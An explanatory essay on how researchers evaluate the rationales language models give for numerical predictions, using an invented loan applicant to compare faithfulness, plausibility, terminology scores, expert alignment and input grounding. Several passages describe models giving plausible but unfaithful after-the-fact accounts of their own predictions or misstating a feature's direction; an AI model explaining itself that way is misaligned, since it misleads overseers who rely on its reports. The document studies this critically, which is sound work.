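# Evaluating the Rationales Language Models Give for Numerical Predictions

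## What is being judged when a model gives a number and a reason?

A rationale is the reason, in ordinary language, that a language model gives for a prediction. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude can give a number for the chance that a borrower will default on a loan, the severity of an injury, or how many patients a trial should recruit. People usually want the reason too, since a number alone gives them nothing to check. The reason is harder to evaluate than the number, because a lender can wait and see who defaults, but no later event settles whether the rationale was good.

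Rationales are hard to judge partly because what counts as a good one depends on who is asking. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) call "explanation" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word that holds several meanings at once. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who pays for the damage to the wall.

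An invented loan application makes the different meanings easier to separate. The applicant earns 4,000 a month and pays 1,800 of that, or 45%, toward existing debts. The applicant made two late payments in the past year and has held the same job for four years. A model reads this file and predicts an 18% chance of default.

### Where the rationale comes from

Each word a language model generates depends on the words before it, so it matters whether the 18% or the rationale came first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the possible orders as probability formulas, where x is the file, y is the number, z is the rationale, and the bar in p(y | x) means "given".

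If the number comes first, the model draws it from p(y | x) and then draws the rationale from p(z | x, y), so the wording of the rationale cannot have affected the number. The rationale is a justification that may or may not match whatever led to 18%. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a typical set of prompts for this order. The first asks a question about an image and allows only the answer. The second asks why the model chose that answer and tells it to mention only objects that were relevant to the decision. The model can appear to follow this instruction while listing objects that played no part.

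Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) argue more bluntly in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that the explanations models give for their outputs are generally narratives written after the fact rather than records of the computation, because models learn to produce plausible text and have no direct access to their own reasoning. "No direct access" may be a little strong, since their own table of studies includes a 2025 finding by Lindsey that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 have some functional awareness of their internal states.

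The model can also work in the reverse order, drawing the rationale from p(z | x) and then the number from p(y | x, z). Chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model works through steps before answering, does this. The rationale can then influence the number. But the number is also conditioned on the file x, so the model might have given 18% whatever rationale it had written. Researchers can test this by deleting or altering parts of the rationale and checking whether the number changes.

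Sun also lists a joint arrangement, p(z, y | x), in which one model learns to produce z and y together. This probability can be factored as either p(y | x) · p(z | x, y) or p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), so the formula alone does not determine what a reader may infer. That also depends on which part the model writes first.

The 18% could instead come from a bank's conventional scoring program, with a language model only writing the explanation. The language model usually works from a table produced by SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations with the others. For the invented applicant, the table might start from a base rate of 10%, add 7 points for the debt burden and 4 for the late payments, and subtract 3 for the steady job to reach 18%.

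In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave language models tables of this kind, cut to the four most important features, and asked for a story of about ten sentences. A second language model then extracted the rank, sign and value that the story gave each feature, and the researchers compared these with the table. Any reader who has the table can repeat this check, but it doesn't test whether the table describes the predictor correctly. SHAP produces the table, and the researchers say they assume it is right.

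The language model may also add material of its own. The stories in that study included general claims that no SHAP table contains, such as that football crowds dislike aggressive play. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) raises the worse possibility that the language model may reverse the sign of a feature when the true direction seems counterintuitive. If the bank's program had learned that long service in one job raises the risk, the language model might write that it lowers the risk, and the loan officer would never find out about the oddity.

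Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several sources of explanation on the same footing. Their measure is simulatability, which is how much a rationale helps an observer predict the model's outputs on other inputs. Three open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An observer, itself a language model (GPT-5-mini), saw one question with the model's answer and had to predict the model's answer to another question on the same passage. It did this once without the explanation and once with it, over 1,204 pairs of questions. The score is the difference:

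Δ = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Explanations written after the answer raised exact-match accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model, while reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18.4 to 24.0 points. Hong and Roth also used an attribution method to find the passage sentence that most influenced the answer. Naming that sentence raised accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 points, but naming the most influential word had almost no effect.

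Some of the gain from reasoning written first comes from help with the passage and the questions, rather than from information about the model. When the observer read Llama-3-8B's reasoning while predicting the other models' answers, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 when predicting Llama's own. Roughly three quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on reading the right model's reasoning. The answers were also short pieces of text, so a new test is needed before applying these figures to numerical predictions.

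### Three rationales for the same 18%

Here are three things that a model might write beside its prediction for the loan applicant.

Rationale A: "Debt payments take 45% of this person's income, and two payments were late in the past year. Four years in the same job lowers the risk. This person will probably repay, but there is a real chance of trouble."

Rationale B: "A debt-to-income ratio of 28% indicates a good ability to repay, but a previous bankruptcy and recent delinquencies raise the probability of default to a subprime level."

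Rationale C: "Debts take 45% of this person's income and two payments came in late over the past year, but this person has held the same job for four years. The risk is negligible."

B reads like the work of a professional. A terminology score counts the terms from a field's vocabulary that a rationale contains. B has six (debt-to-income ratio, repayment capacity, bankruptcy, delinquencies, probability of default and subprime), and A and C have none.

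Input grounding, the share of a rationale's statements about the case that the input supports, reverses the order. B makes three such statements, but it gives the wrong debt ratio and cites a bankruptcy that isn't in the file. Only its statement about delinquencies (late payments) is supported, so it scores 1/3. A and C also make three statements each, and the file supports all of them, so both score 3/3.

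Expert alignment is the degree to which a rationale relies on the considerations that experts use for the task. Suppose experienced lenders look at debt burden, payment history and steadiness of income. A and C use all three. B uses the first two but gets the facts wrong, so a rationale can rely on the right considerations and still misdescribe the applicant. A rationale can also be accurate but irrelevant. It would be true to remark that 4,000 is a round number, but lenders would not use that fact to assess the applicant.

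C's facts are true and its considerations are sensible, but its last sentence calls an 18% chance of default negligible. No lender would agree, since that is nearly one in five. C therefore fails on number-rationale agreement, which means that the stated reasons support the number given with them. B more or less passes, because a borrower with sound capacity and a bad history might well default about that often. However, B's reasons don't describe the borrower being assessed.

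| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit terms | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Statements that the file supports | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Expert considerations in use | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reasons fit 18% | yes | roughly | no |

Other properties can only be judged from more than one rationale. Stability is how similar the numbers and reasons remain when someone reruns or rewords the same case. A model that gave B in all ten of ten runs, including the bankruptcy, would be perfectly stable. Measured stability also depends on what is compared. *NEURON* (2026), a system that writes up clinical predictions from SHAP values, compares which clinical factors its narratives mention, and the set hardly changed over 30 repeated runs. Comparing mentions makes sense because the wording always varies a little. But A and C mention exactly the same factors, so a model that alternated between them would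 count as stable by that measure, even though one describes a real chance of trouble and the other a negligible risk.

Specialisation is how much more field-specific and case-specific a fine-tuned model's rationales are than the base model's. The base model has not yet been trained on the task in question, though it may already have been trained to follow instructions. The fine-tuned model is the same model after further training on examples from the task or field. If the base model wrote A and the fine-tuned model wrote B, the vocabulary would have become more specialised but the link to this particular applicant would have weakened, and a single number for both changes would hide that difference.

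Most studies score thousands of rationales, too many to discuss one at a time like this. They use a rubric, a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring a text against them, and often have a language model, called an LLM judge, do the scoring.

### Convincing the reader and describing the model

None of the checks so far examines the process that produced the 18%. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable a rationale seems to a reader, while faithfulness is whether it reflects what determined the model's prediction.

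Rationale A is true and sensible, but it may not reflect how the model reached its prediction. If a tester removed both late payments from the file and the prediction stayed at 18%, then changed only the applicant's postcode and it rose to 31%, A would be an unfaithful account of the prediction. Rationale B is false, but if the model had misread the debt ratio as 28% and mistaken a stray phrase for a bankruptcy, B would be a fair report of what produced the number. Comparing a rationale with the file therefore tests only whether it is true of the applicant, not whether it explains the model's prediction.

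Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations from human-written ones. The component learns to sound like people, but nothing in its training ties its text to the system's decision. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it, as they would with an obviously silly one.

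Readers are easily satisfied, which makes the problem worse. Gilpin and her co-authors cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people accept an empty explanation if it has the grammatical form of one. Presentation also matters a lot. In the evaluation of *NEURON*, raw SHAP output scored 0.558 overall on human-aligned criteria and the written narratives scored 0.807, although the narratives presumably contained no information about the predictor that the SHAP values lacked.

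Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness must not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people cannot see whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. If they could, they would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with reference answers written by people, since these reflect what the model should have done. Nor do they accept better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. Their example is a deliberately absurd system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning.

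Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than keep proving that each method fails somewhere, because any explanation of a few sentences simplifies and will therefore depart from the model at some point.

Simulatability does not fit neatly under either faithfulness or plausibility. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses it as the test of faithfulness, on the grounds that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model behaves on related inputs. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) discuss nearly the same measurement under plausibility in their survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. Hong and Roth's result with borrowed reasoning suggests that neither label is quite right, since an explanation can help the observer just by supplying some of the reasoning needed to answer the question. It is safer to report simulatability under its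 own name.

### What changes when the answer is a number

Researchers developed most of these ideas on tasks with a few possible answers, such as true or false, and some of the resulting practices work poorly for numerical predictions.

First, a numerical prediction can be wrong by a little or a lot. Suppose that 20 of every 100 applicants with files like this one default. A prediction of 18% is 2 points off and a prediction of 2% is 18 points off, but a 50% cut-off gives both the same label, "will repay". Rationale C would fit that label, and its word "negligible" looks wrong only beside the number.

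The direction of a reason is clear only if the outcome is stated. "Late payments have a positive effect" could mean that they raise the chance of default or that they are good news. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by instructing the writing model to describe every contribution relative to one named outcome. A reason can also get the size of an effect wrong. Nothing in C contradicts the fact that late payments are bad, but C gives them too little weight, an error that checking only the signs would miss.

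Models can be wrong even about the direction in which a feature moves their own predictions. For *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models for probabilities of bankruptcy, loan repayment and the lapse of a professional licence. Separately, they asked each model whether each feature had a positive, neutral or negative impact, and compared the replies with the direction that SHAP found in the model's predictions. When the prompt also asked for a brief explanation, the best model, Gemma-2-9B, matched SHAP on 57% of features on average and the worst, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 29%. Guessing would give 33%. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models reacted more to feature names, such as "profit" or "liabilities", than to the features' role in the data.

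These models had 3 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The questions were also about features in general, not any one applicant. Still, the study establishes that a model can give a general account of its task that its own numbers contradict.

Small changes in a prediction also matter when testing whether an explanation is faithful. A common test inserts a word into the input and, if the answer flips, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Sun describes how later tests moved from flips to shifts in the probabilities of the answers. If removing one late payment lowers an applicant's predicted probability from 18% to 14%, a test that only detects flips at a 50% cut-off will miss the change. But the four-point drop is meaningful only if it exceeds the model's ordinary variation. If repeated runs on the unchanged file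 range from 15% to 21%, a single result of 14% is weak evidence that removing the payment had any effect.

### One name, several measures

Metric names are a poor guide to what researchers computed. Jacovi and Goldberg noted in 2020 that other authors called plausibility "persuasiveness" and called faithfulness "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy". Using one word for different measurements does more harm than using different words for the same one, because it leads readers to compare unrelated scores.

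"Consistency" is a good example. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean the absence of contradiction and sensibly distinguishes self-consistency, where a rationale does not contradict itself, from source consistency, where it does not contradict the given information. B lacks source consistency. C conflicts with the 18%, but neither definition covers that conflict if the number is not part of the rationale. This is a reason to give number-rationale agreement its own name.

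*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) defines consistency as different models reaching the same answer when they receive the same reasoning. On one task, computing a clinical value from a patient's notes, shared reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to 66%, even after the researchers had removed explicit statements of the answer. In some cases, the models agreed on a wrong value.

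The word can also suggest agreement between repeated runs, which is stability, or agreement with the reasons people give. Sun describes overlap with human annotations as a stand-in for plausibility, and Ichmoukhamedov and his co-authors use the term "human similarity" for agreement with people's reasons. This kind of agreement is closest to expert alignment if the people are experts, and it gives no information about how the model reached its prediction.

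"Faithfulness" has an even wider range of meanings. Ichmoukhamedov and his co-authors use it to mean fidelity to the SHAP table. Li and colleagues ask whether the model's actual computation or the provided evidence supports the rationale, but these are two different properties, and rationale A can have one without the other. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) reports faithfulness as text similarity and entailment (whether one text follows from another), and judges its examples by closeness to a reference rationale, a kind of measure that Jacovi and Goldberg assign to plausibility. In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) even include a count of field-specific words as a measure of faithfulness.

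They call that count "Domain Terminology Consistency". *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal answers, keeps the name but uses it for a rating from 1 to 5 of how precisely and consistently an answer uses legal terms. Two papers that report this metric could therefore have measured different things.

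## Does expert vocabulary in a rationale show expert reasoning?

Professionals in most fields use words that outsiders rarely do, so a rationale full of those words looks expert. A program can count them quickly and get the same result every time, which makes terminology scores attractive to researchers with thousands of rationales to grade. But the count depends on several choices that readers of the score seldom see.

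### How to build a terminology score

The evaluator first chooses a word list, perhaps from a glossary or a collection of professional reports. For the loan example, suppose the list is the six credit terms already counted in rationale B.

A program then searches each rationale for these entries. Rationale B, the one with the wrong debt ratio and the invented bankruptcy, contains four of them word for word. It also contains "delinquencies", which the program matches to "delinquency" only if it reduces words to their dictionary form, and "ability to repay", which the program finds only if the evaluator has listed it as a variant of "repayment capacity". With both steps, the program finds all six.

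Deciding which variants of a term to accept is hard, though. "Ability to repay" is ordinary English, and an evaluator who accepts it will struggle to explain why "two payments were late" in rationale A shouldn't count as "delinquency". If the program accepted every paraphrase, it would count several of the same terms in A as in B, and the score would no longer measure vocabulary.

Dividing the number of expert terms by the number of words keeps long rationales from scoring higher just because they are long. B has six terms in 27 words, or about 22 per 100 words, while A has none in 39. But by this measure a one-word rationale, "Subprime", would get the maximum score of 100 terms per 100 words.

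Finally, the evaluator can use thresholds to turn the count into a score between 0 and 1. Qian and colleagues do this without dividing by length. A text with five or more terms scores 1.0, one with three or four scores 0.8, one with one or two scores 0.5, and one with none scores 0.2. Every text in a field without a word list gets 0.5. Under this rule, B scores 1.0, or 0.8 if only exact matches count. A and C, the two rationales with true facts, score 0.2.

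Correcting the errors in B would not raise its score. Changing the false 28% to the true 45% would not change the term count, and deleting the invented bankruptcy would lower it from six to five. Writing "no previous bankruptcy" would restore the sixth term, because the program searches for the word regardless of how it is used. The rule also counts every occurrence of a term, so a text that repeated "subprime" five times would apparently get full marks.

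### A test on 90,608 outputs

The terminology count is one of six scores in the Structured Explainability Framework (SEF), which Qian and colleagues modelled on legal and military writing conventions that put the conclusion first. SEF also includes a prompt that asks for the answer, then the key facts, an analysis and a conclusion. Three of the scores cover presentation, such as how explicitly the text states its answer. The other three count technical terms, phrases such as "based on", and specific details such as numbers and quotations. B's false 28% would count as a specific detail. The researchers group these three scores under faithfulness, although none of the three measures how the model reached its answer.

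The researchers tested whether the scores track anything useful by having four open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters answer 1,618 yes-or-no questions about consumer contracts, hearsay evidence, biomedical abstracts and financial news. They used seven prompting methods, including SEF, and report 90,608 outputs. That is twice the 45,304 that four models, seven methods and 1,618 questions would give, and they don't explain the difference.

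Across these outputs, the terminology score had a correlation of 0.20 with whether the answer was correct, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation in correctness (0.20² = 0.04). This was the weakest correlation among the six scores, while the score for stating the answer explicitly reached 0.42. All six correlations were significant at p < 0.001, but with this many outputs, treated as independent, a correlation of about 0.011 would be significant too.

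Even the correlation of 0.20 may overstate the link, because it pools all the tasks. If biomedical answers contain more listed terms than hearsay answers, and the biomedical questions are also easier, the pooled correlation will be positive even if the terms make no difference within either task. SEF's accuracy did differ widely between the two tasks, at 89.5% on the biomedical questions and 54.5% on hearsay. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs may not be independent and that their correlations show only an association.

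They also ran an ablation, removing parts of the prompt to see what each contributed. The full SEF prompt averaged 83.9% accuracy. Without the instruction to use precise terminology, accuracy fell to 79.6%. Removing that instruction together with the two about evidence and specific facts also gave 79.6%, so the effects of the three instructions don't simply add up. Removing all the presentation instructions cut accuracy to 51.0% overall and to 35.1% on financial news. The financial news result is well below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no task, and I suspect the scoring program could no longer find an answer in many of the outputs.

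The ablation also measured the accuracy of the answers, not the quality of the explanations. Telling a model to use precise terms may help it recall the right legal test, for example, but that wouldn't make the number of such terms a good measure of a rationale.

There is also some circularity, because the SEF prompt calls for precise legal, medical or financial terminology, which the SEF score then counts. A model that follows the prompt will score well whether or not its reasoning has improved. Computing the correlations over all seven methods reduces this problem but does not remove it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that a response can score well while containing factual errors, and they warn that a well-structured justification may make a wrong answer more convincing.

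### Cue words from the case itself

With a fixed word list, a rationale earns credit for "bankruptcy" whether or not the applicant ever went bankrupt. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) made a new list for each case, using only words from the input. A simple classifier, trained on the same kind of text, gave each word a weight for or against a label. Patil then measured what share of the strongest words on each side appeared in the explanation that the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave for its own label.

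Explanations of correctly labelled news stories mentioned 53% of the top five supporting words and 15% of the top five contradicting ones. For wrongly labelled stories the figures were 47% and 25%. Film reviews and short descriptions of films, companies and other entities showed the same pattern.

The set-up may explain part of this pattern. In one passage, Patil defines support relative to the label the simple classifier chose. If the language model chose a different label and argued for it, its explanation would naturally mention words that count against the classifier's choice. Patil also says that the measure compares explanations with outside evidence and does not show what drove the language model.

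On the loan file, this method would give B no credit for the bankruptcy. It would also give no credit for "delinquencies" if the file uses "late payments", because it matches words rather than meanings. It would handle the debt ratio badly too, because a classifier that treats 45% as a word cannot learn that 44% means nearly the same thing.

### Hiding terms and filling the gaps

Another approach tests whether a term fits its sentence. In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026) had language models explain one-week forecasts of the NASDAQ-100, an index of large American companies' shares. To score the explanations, they adapted the cloze test, a reading exercise from the 1950s in which people fill in missing words.

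Their program labels each word by part of speech and hides content words, such as nouns, adjectives and words for direction. For each hidden word, it offers the original alongside wrong options of the same part of speech, so that grammar alone doesn't reveal the answer. A language model picks one, and the score is the percentage it gets right.

This catches nonsense that would score well on a term count. "Subprime delinquency refinances the bankruptcy of the debt-to-income ratio" contains four terms from the list, but if one were missing, a reader could only guess it. Plain language can also score well. Most readers would complete "two payments were ___ in the past year" with "late", so A would no longer score below B for avoiding jargon.

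However, B would still do well. In "a previous ___ and recent delinquencies raise the probability of default", "bankruptcy" is an easy guess, even for a model that is not given the loan file. The test can also penalise an accurate rationale. If a bank program counts long service against applicants, an accurate rationale would say that long service "raises" the risk, but most readers would fill that gap with "lowers".

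The results of Mundhra and colleagues support this. A bare prompt scored 45.2 on the gap-filling test. Adding summaries of the numerical data raised the score to only 45.3, while adding examples of good and bad market reports raised it to 51.3. They measured the rate of contradictions separately, and it fell from 0.087 to 0.065 with the data summaries but was 0.090 with the examples. So the prompt with the best gap-filling score also had the highest rate of contradictions. The test seems to measure how closely a text follows the conventions of its genre.

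Readers may not want more expert vocabulary. The researchers also asked three people who used market reports at work to assess three of the generated reports, and heavy jargon was a recurring complaint.

### Checking claims against experts' criteria

Measuring expert alignment requires a record of the considerations that experts use. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) provides such records for seven tasks. In two of them, models had to give numbers, estimating two properties of the universe from maps of matter and rating politeness from 1 to 5. In the other five, they had to classify exploding stars and other changing objects in the sky, name the emotion in a comment, mark safe and unsafe areas in images of gallbladder surgery, and predict cardiac arrest and sepsis.

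OpenAI's o3, a language model, searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria for each task. Ten experts, among them surgeons, astrophysicists and psychologists, then removed, added and refined criteria. One sepsis criterion is that age over 65 makes rapid progression and death more likely. The experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but people who review a plausible list may also notice fewer omissions than people who write one from scratch.

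With the list in hand, a language model scores each explanation in four stages:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions, so saying the same thing twice earns nothing extra.
2. It sets aside claims that the input does not support or that do not help explain the prediction. These score 0. About 77% of claims pass.
3. For each criterion, it gathers the related claims and labels the group complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). Grouping matters because some criteria need several facts. A high temperature alone does not meet a standard sepsis checklist, but it may do so together with a fast heart rate.
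4. Each claim takes the highest label among its groups, and the final score is the average over all n claims, including those that scored 0:

score = (claim 1 + claim 2 + … + claim n) / n

Taking the highest label protects a claim that fits one criterion well and another only loosely.

In the loan example, suppose lenders agreed on three criteria. Debt payments above 40% of income and two or more late payments in a year each raise the risk, while at least two years in the same job with a steady income lowers it. Leaving aside its closing assessment, A makes three claims. The debt and late-payment claims are complete and score 1 each. The job claim is partial and scores 0.5, because A does not mention whether the income was steady. A's overall score is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83.

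B also makes three claims. The false debt ratio and the invented bankruptcy each get 0, and "recent delinquencies" gets 0.5 because it is true but vague. B therefore averages 0.17 to A's 0.83, which reverses their ranking by terminology count. C also scores 0.83 because it makes the same factual claims as A, and this score does not measure whether a rationale agrees with its number.

Havaldar and colleagues checked the pipeline by hand on 35 explanations containing 295 claims. Accuracy was 94% for splitting claims, 87% for filtering and grouping, and 92% for the alignment labels, with half credit for borderline cases. The experts had trained the checkers, who were machine-learning doctoral students and co-authors. Agreement between checkers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for splitting but only about 0.40 for the later stages. Those stages involve most of the judgement,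 and the low agreement makes their accuracy figures less reliable than they look.

The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the labels, with some exceptions. For example, the pipeline gave full marks to the claim that fading across all wavelengths confirmed a particular type of supernova. The astrophysicists thought it deserved only partial credit, because many brief events in the sky fade that way.

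In the main experiment, six models from 2025 each explained 100 examples per task. Scores for emotion reached 0.92, while scores for sepsis ranged from 0.30 to 0.56. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to question themselves, did not consistently raise scores.

Better explanations did not reliably come with better answers, either. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly classified 3.6% of the astronomical objects, yet its explanations scored 0.63. On the maps of matter, GPT-5.2 Pro's explanations were more expert-aligned than Claude Opus 4.5's (0.90 against 0.77), but its numerical estimates had a larger average squared error (0.060 against 0.035). Evidently, a model can describe the features experts look for without being able to turn them into the right number.

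The researchers conclude that alignment and accuracy are largely independent, but a little more caution is warranted because their test could easily have missed a link as weak as the one Qian and colleagues found for terminology. They calculated that, with 100 examples, the test had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.20.

### Matching a person's reasons one to one

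The average over claims is also flawed because it doesn't penalise a rationale for leaving reasons out. A rationale consisting only of "Debts take 45% of this person's income" would score 1.0 and beat A. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead measure how many of a person's reasons the model recovers.

The tested models had to choose the better of two chatbot responses. The data included written reasons from human annotators, which GPT-5 split into separate points, about four per case over 1,000 cases. Each tested model listed five reasons and then gave its verdict. A language model scored how well each of these reasons matched each human point, from 0 (missing, contradictory or vague) to 1 (a full match).

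Each reason may pair with only one human point. The program chooses the pairs that give the highest total, and the score for the case is:

recovered share = highest total of the paired scores / number of human points

The pairing rule stops a model from getting credit more than once for the same broad remark. Suppose a lender gave three reasons for the 18%: the debt burden, the two late payments and the steady job. The remark "this person's finances look strained" might half match both the debt burden and the late payments. The rule lowers the score for that remark from 1 point out of 3 to half a point.

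The best of the 19 models recovered only around 40% of the human annotators' points. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of one annotator's points a second annotator would recover, and that share may also be well below 100%.

Comparisons between models are more informative. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the response that the annotators preferred. The o3 rationale faulted the other response for exceeding the limit and never naming the product, and it included three of the four human points. The o3-mini rationale cited the preferred response's emoji and "Under 100 Characters" label as strengths, and included none of the human points.

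Training can push models toward the second kind of reasoning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, its recovered share fell from 0.25 to 0.21. Its reasons shifted toward generic praise and statements such as "the code has a logical error", which sound professional but do not locate the error. When they also rewarded the model for matching human reasons, the share rose to 0.37. On creative writing, which the training data did not cover, it rose only from 0.24 to 0.25.

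Anyone who uses this method for numerical predictions will need to change the instructions for splitting the human reasons, because they keep only criticisms. Applied to a loan file, they would probably drop the four years in the same job, which count in the applicant's favour.

### Comparing whole texts by similarity

Splitting and matching reasons takes work, and a cheaper option is to compare two whole rationales at once. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

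cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) used this measure in a study of 30 student emails written in Chinese. Seven models and a certified rater each marked the emails from 0 to 6 and gave a rationale for each mark. If similar rationales reflect similar reasoning, two rationales should be most alike when their marks agree.

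In Hua and colleagues' tables, the rationales of six of the seven models were, on average, more similar to the rater's when the model's mark differed from the rater's by one point than when the marks matched. Average similarity was 0.54 against 0.46 for GPT-3.5, and 0.62 against 0.57 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hua and colleagues write the opposite, that similarity was consistently higher when the marks matched. One of the six comparisons rests on a single email, and most of the differences are small compared with the ordinary spread, so the safest reading is that the data show no clear link between matching marks and similar rationales. GPT-4o's marks agreed best with the rater's, but its rationales were less similar to the rater's than those of OpenAI's o1, whose marks agreed much less well.

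The preparation of the texts may have contributed, because the researchers removed common words using a standard list that includes "no" and "not". A rationale saying that errors "do not obscure meaning" would then look the same as one saying that they "obscure meaning", although the marking guide uses that distinction to separate weak emails from adequate ones.

Even with those words left in, overall similarity mostly reflects shared topics. A and C share nearly everything except the conclusion, so their vectors would probably be close together. If a lender wrote the reference rationale in professional language, B might well be closer to it than A is.

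### Good reasons that no expert listed

Every comparison with experts is open to the objection that a rationale can be right for reasons the experts did not write down. The loan file shows, for example, that after debt payments the applicant has 2,200 a month left for rent, food and everything else. That is relevant, but it isn't among the experts' three criteria.

The table shows how several versions of the loan rationale score under both methods, using the invented criteria and the lender's three reasons from above. "Recent delinquencies" again counts as half a match.

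| Rationale | Average over claims | Share of lender's reasons recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| A plus "2,200 a month remains after debt payments" | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| A plus "4,000 is a round number" | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Only "Debts take 45% of this person's income" | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Adding the sound reason lowers the average over claims as much as adding the silly one, and neither changes the share recovered. Wang and colleagues report a real example. DeepSeek-R1 criticised a story for leaving out a team's leader, a concrete point that the annotators had not listed. The point did not affect the model's score, which was still 100% for recovering the three listed points. The limit of five reasons does penalise unlisted reasons slightly, since each one takes a place that a listed reason could have filled.

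It is harder to say how often the problem arises. In the sample that Havaldar and colleagues checked by hand, 211 of 295 claims (72%) aligned with a criterion. Across the benchmark, 77% of claims passed the filter for support and relevance. These figures describe different samples, but they suggest that only about one claim in twenty was relevant and supported by the input yet matched no criterion.

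That estimate may be too low, because the pipeline can stretch a criterion to cover a claim that doesn't belong there. The heart specialists, for example, objected that it treated an age of 30 as "advanced". The sepsis specialists objected more broadly that doctors diagnose more flexibly than any fixed scoring system allows. This objection will matter more for models that predict better than experts, since experts may not have considered some of the models' useful reasons.

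Havaldar and colleagues designed their criteria so that users can replace them, which partly remedies the problem. An evaluator could report supported but unmatched claims separately instead of scoring them 0, and ask experts to rule on them. The experts would then add the 2,200 to the list but not the round number. Ideally, they should judge such claims without knowing that a model wrote them. Otherwise the list, which a language model first drafted, may drift toward whatever models tend to say.

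## Are the rationale's statements about the case true?

Rationale B scored badly on expert alignment because the loan file supports neither the 28% debt ratio nor the bankruptcy it mentions. Such errors are easy to spot in a file of a few lines, but many inputs are far longer. The children's medical records in *EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 100,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a novel. Rereading a record that long to check one sentence about a premature birth would take too much time, so researchers try to automate the check.

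### Splitting the rationale into claims

The evaluator first splits the rationale into claims that can each be true or false. Checking the whole text at once works less well because the correct statements around an error make it harder to detect, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out.

A language model usually splits the rationale into claims, and it may remove mistakes as it does so. If it turned B's "debt-to-income ratio of 28%" into "the applicant has debts", the error would be gone before anyone checked the claims. *Decomposed Entailment* therefore instructs the model to copy claims word for word. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) instead requires each claim to make sense on its own, so the model has to replace pronouns. A sensible compromise is to replace the pronouns and copy everything else.

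Only claims about the case belong on the list. "Four years in the same job lowers the risk" combines a fact about the applicant (four years in the same job) with a general claim about lending that the evaluator could not confirm from any loan file. "This person will probably repay" restates the prediction, so the evaluator should compare it with the 18% instead of listing it.

The evaluator then finds the part of the input that bears on each claim and labels the claim supported, contradicted or absent.

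| Claim | Rationale | Relevant part of the file | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts take 45% of income | A, C | 1,800 of 4,000 a month | supported |
| Two payments were late in the past year | A, C | two late payments | supported |
| Four years in the same job | A, C | four years in the job | supported |
| Debt-to-income ratio of 28% | B | 1,800 of 4,000 a month | contradicted |
| Previous bankruptcy | B | none | absent |
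| Recent delinquencies | B | two late payments | supported |

The score is the supported share:

input grounding = supported / (supported + contradicted + absent)

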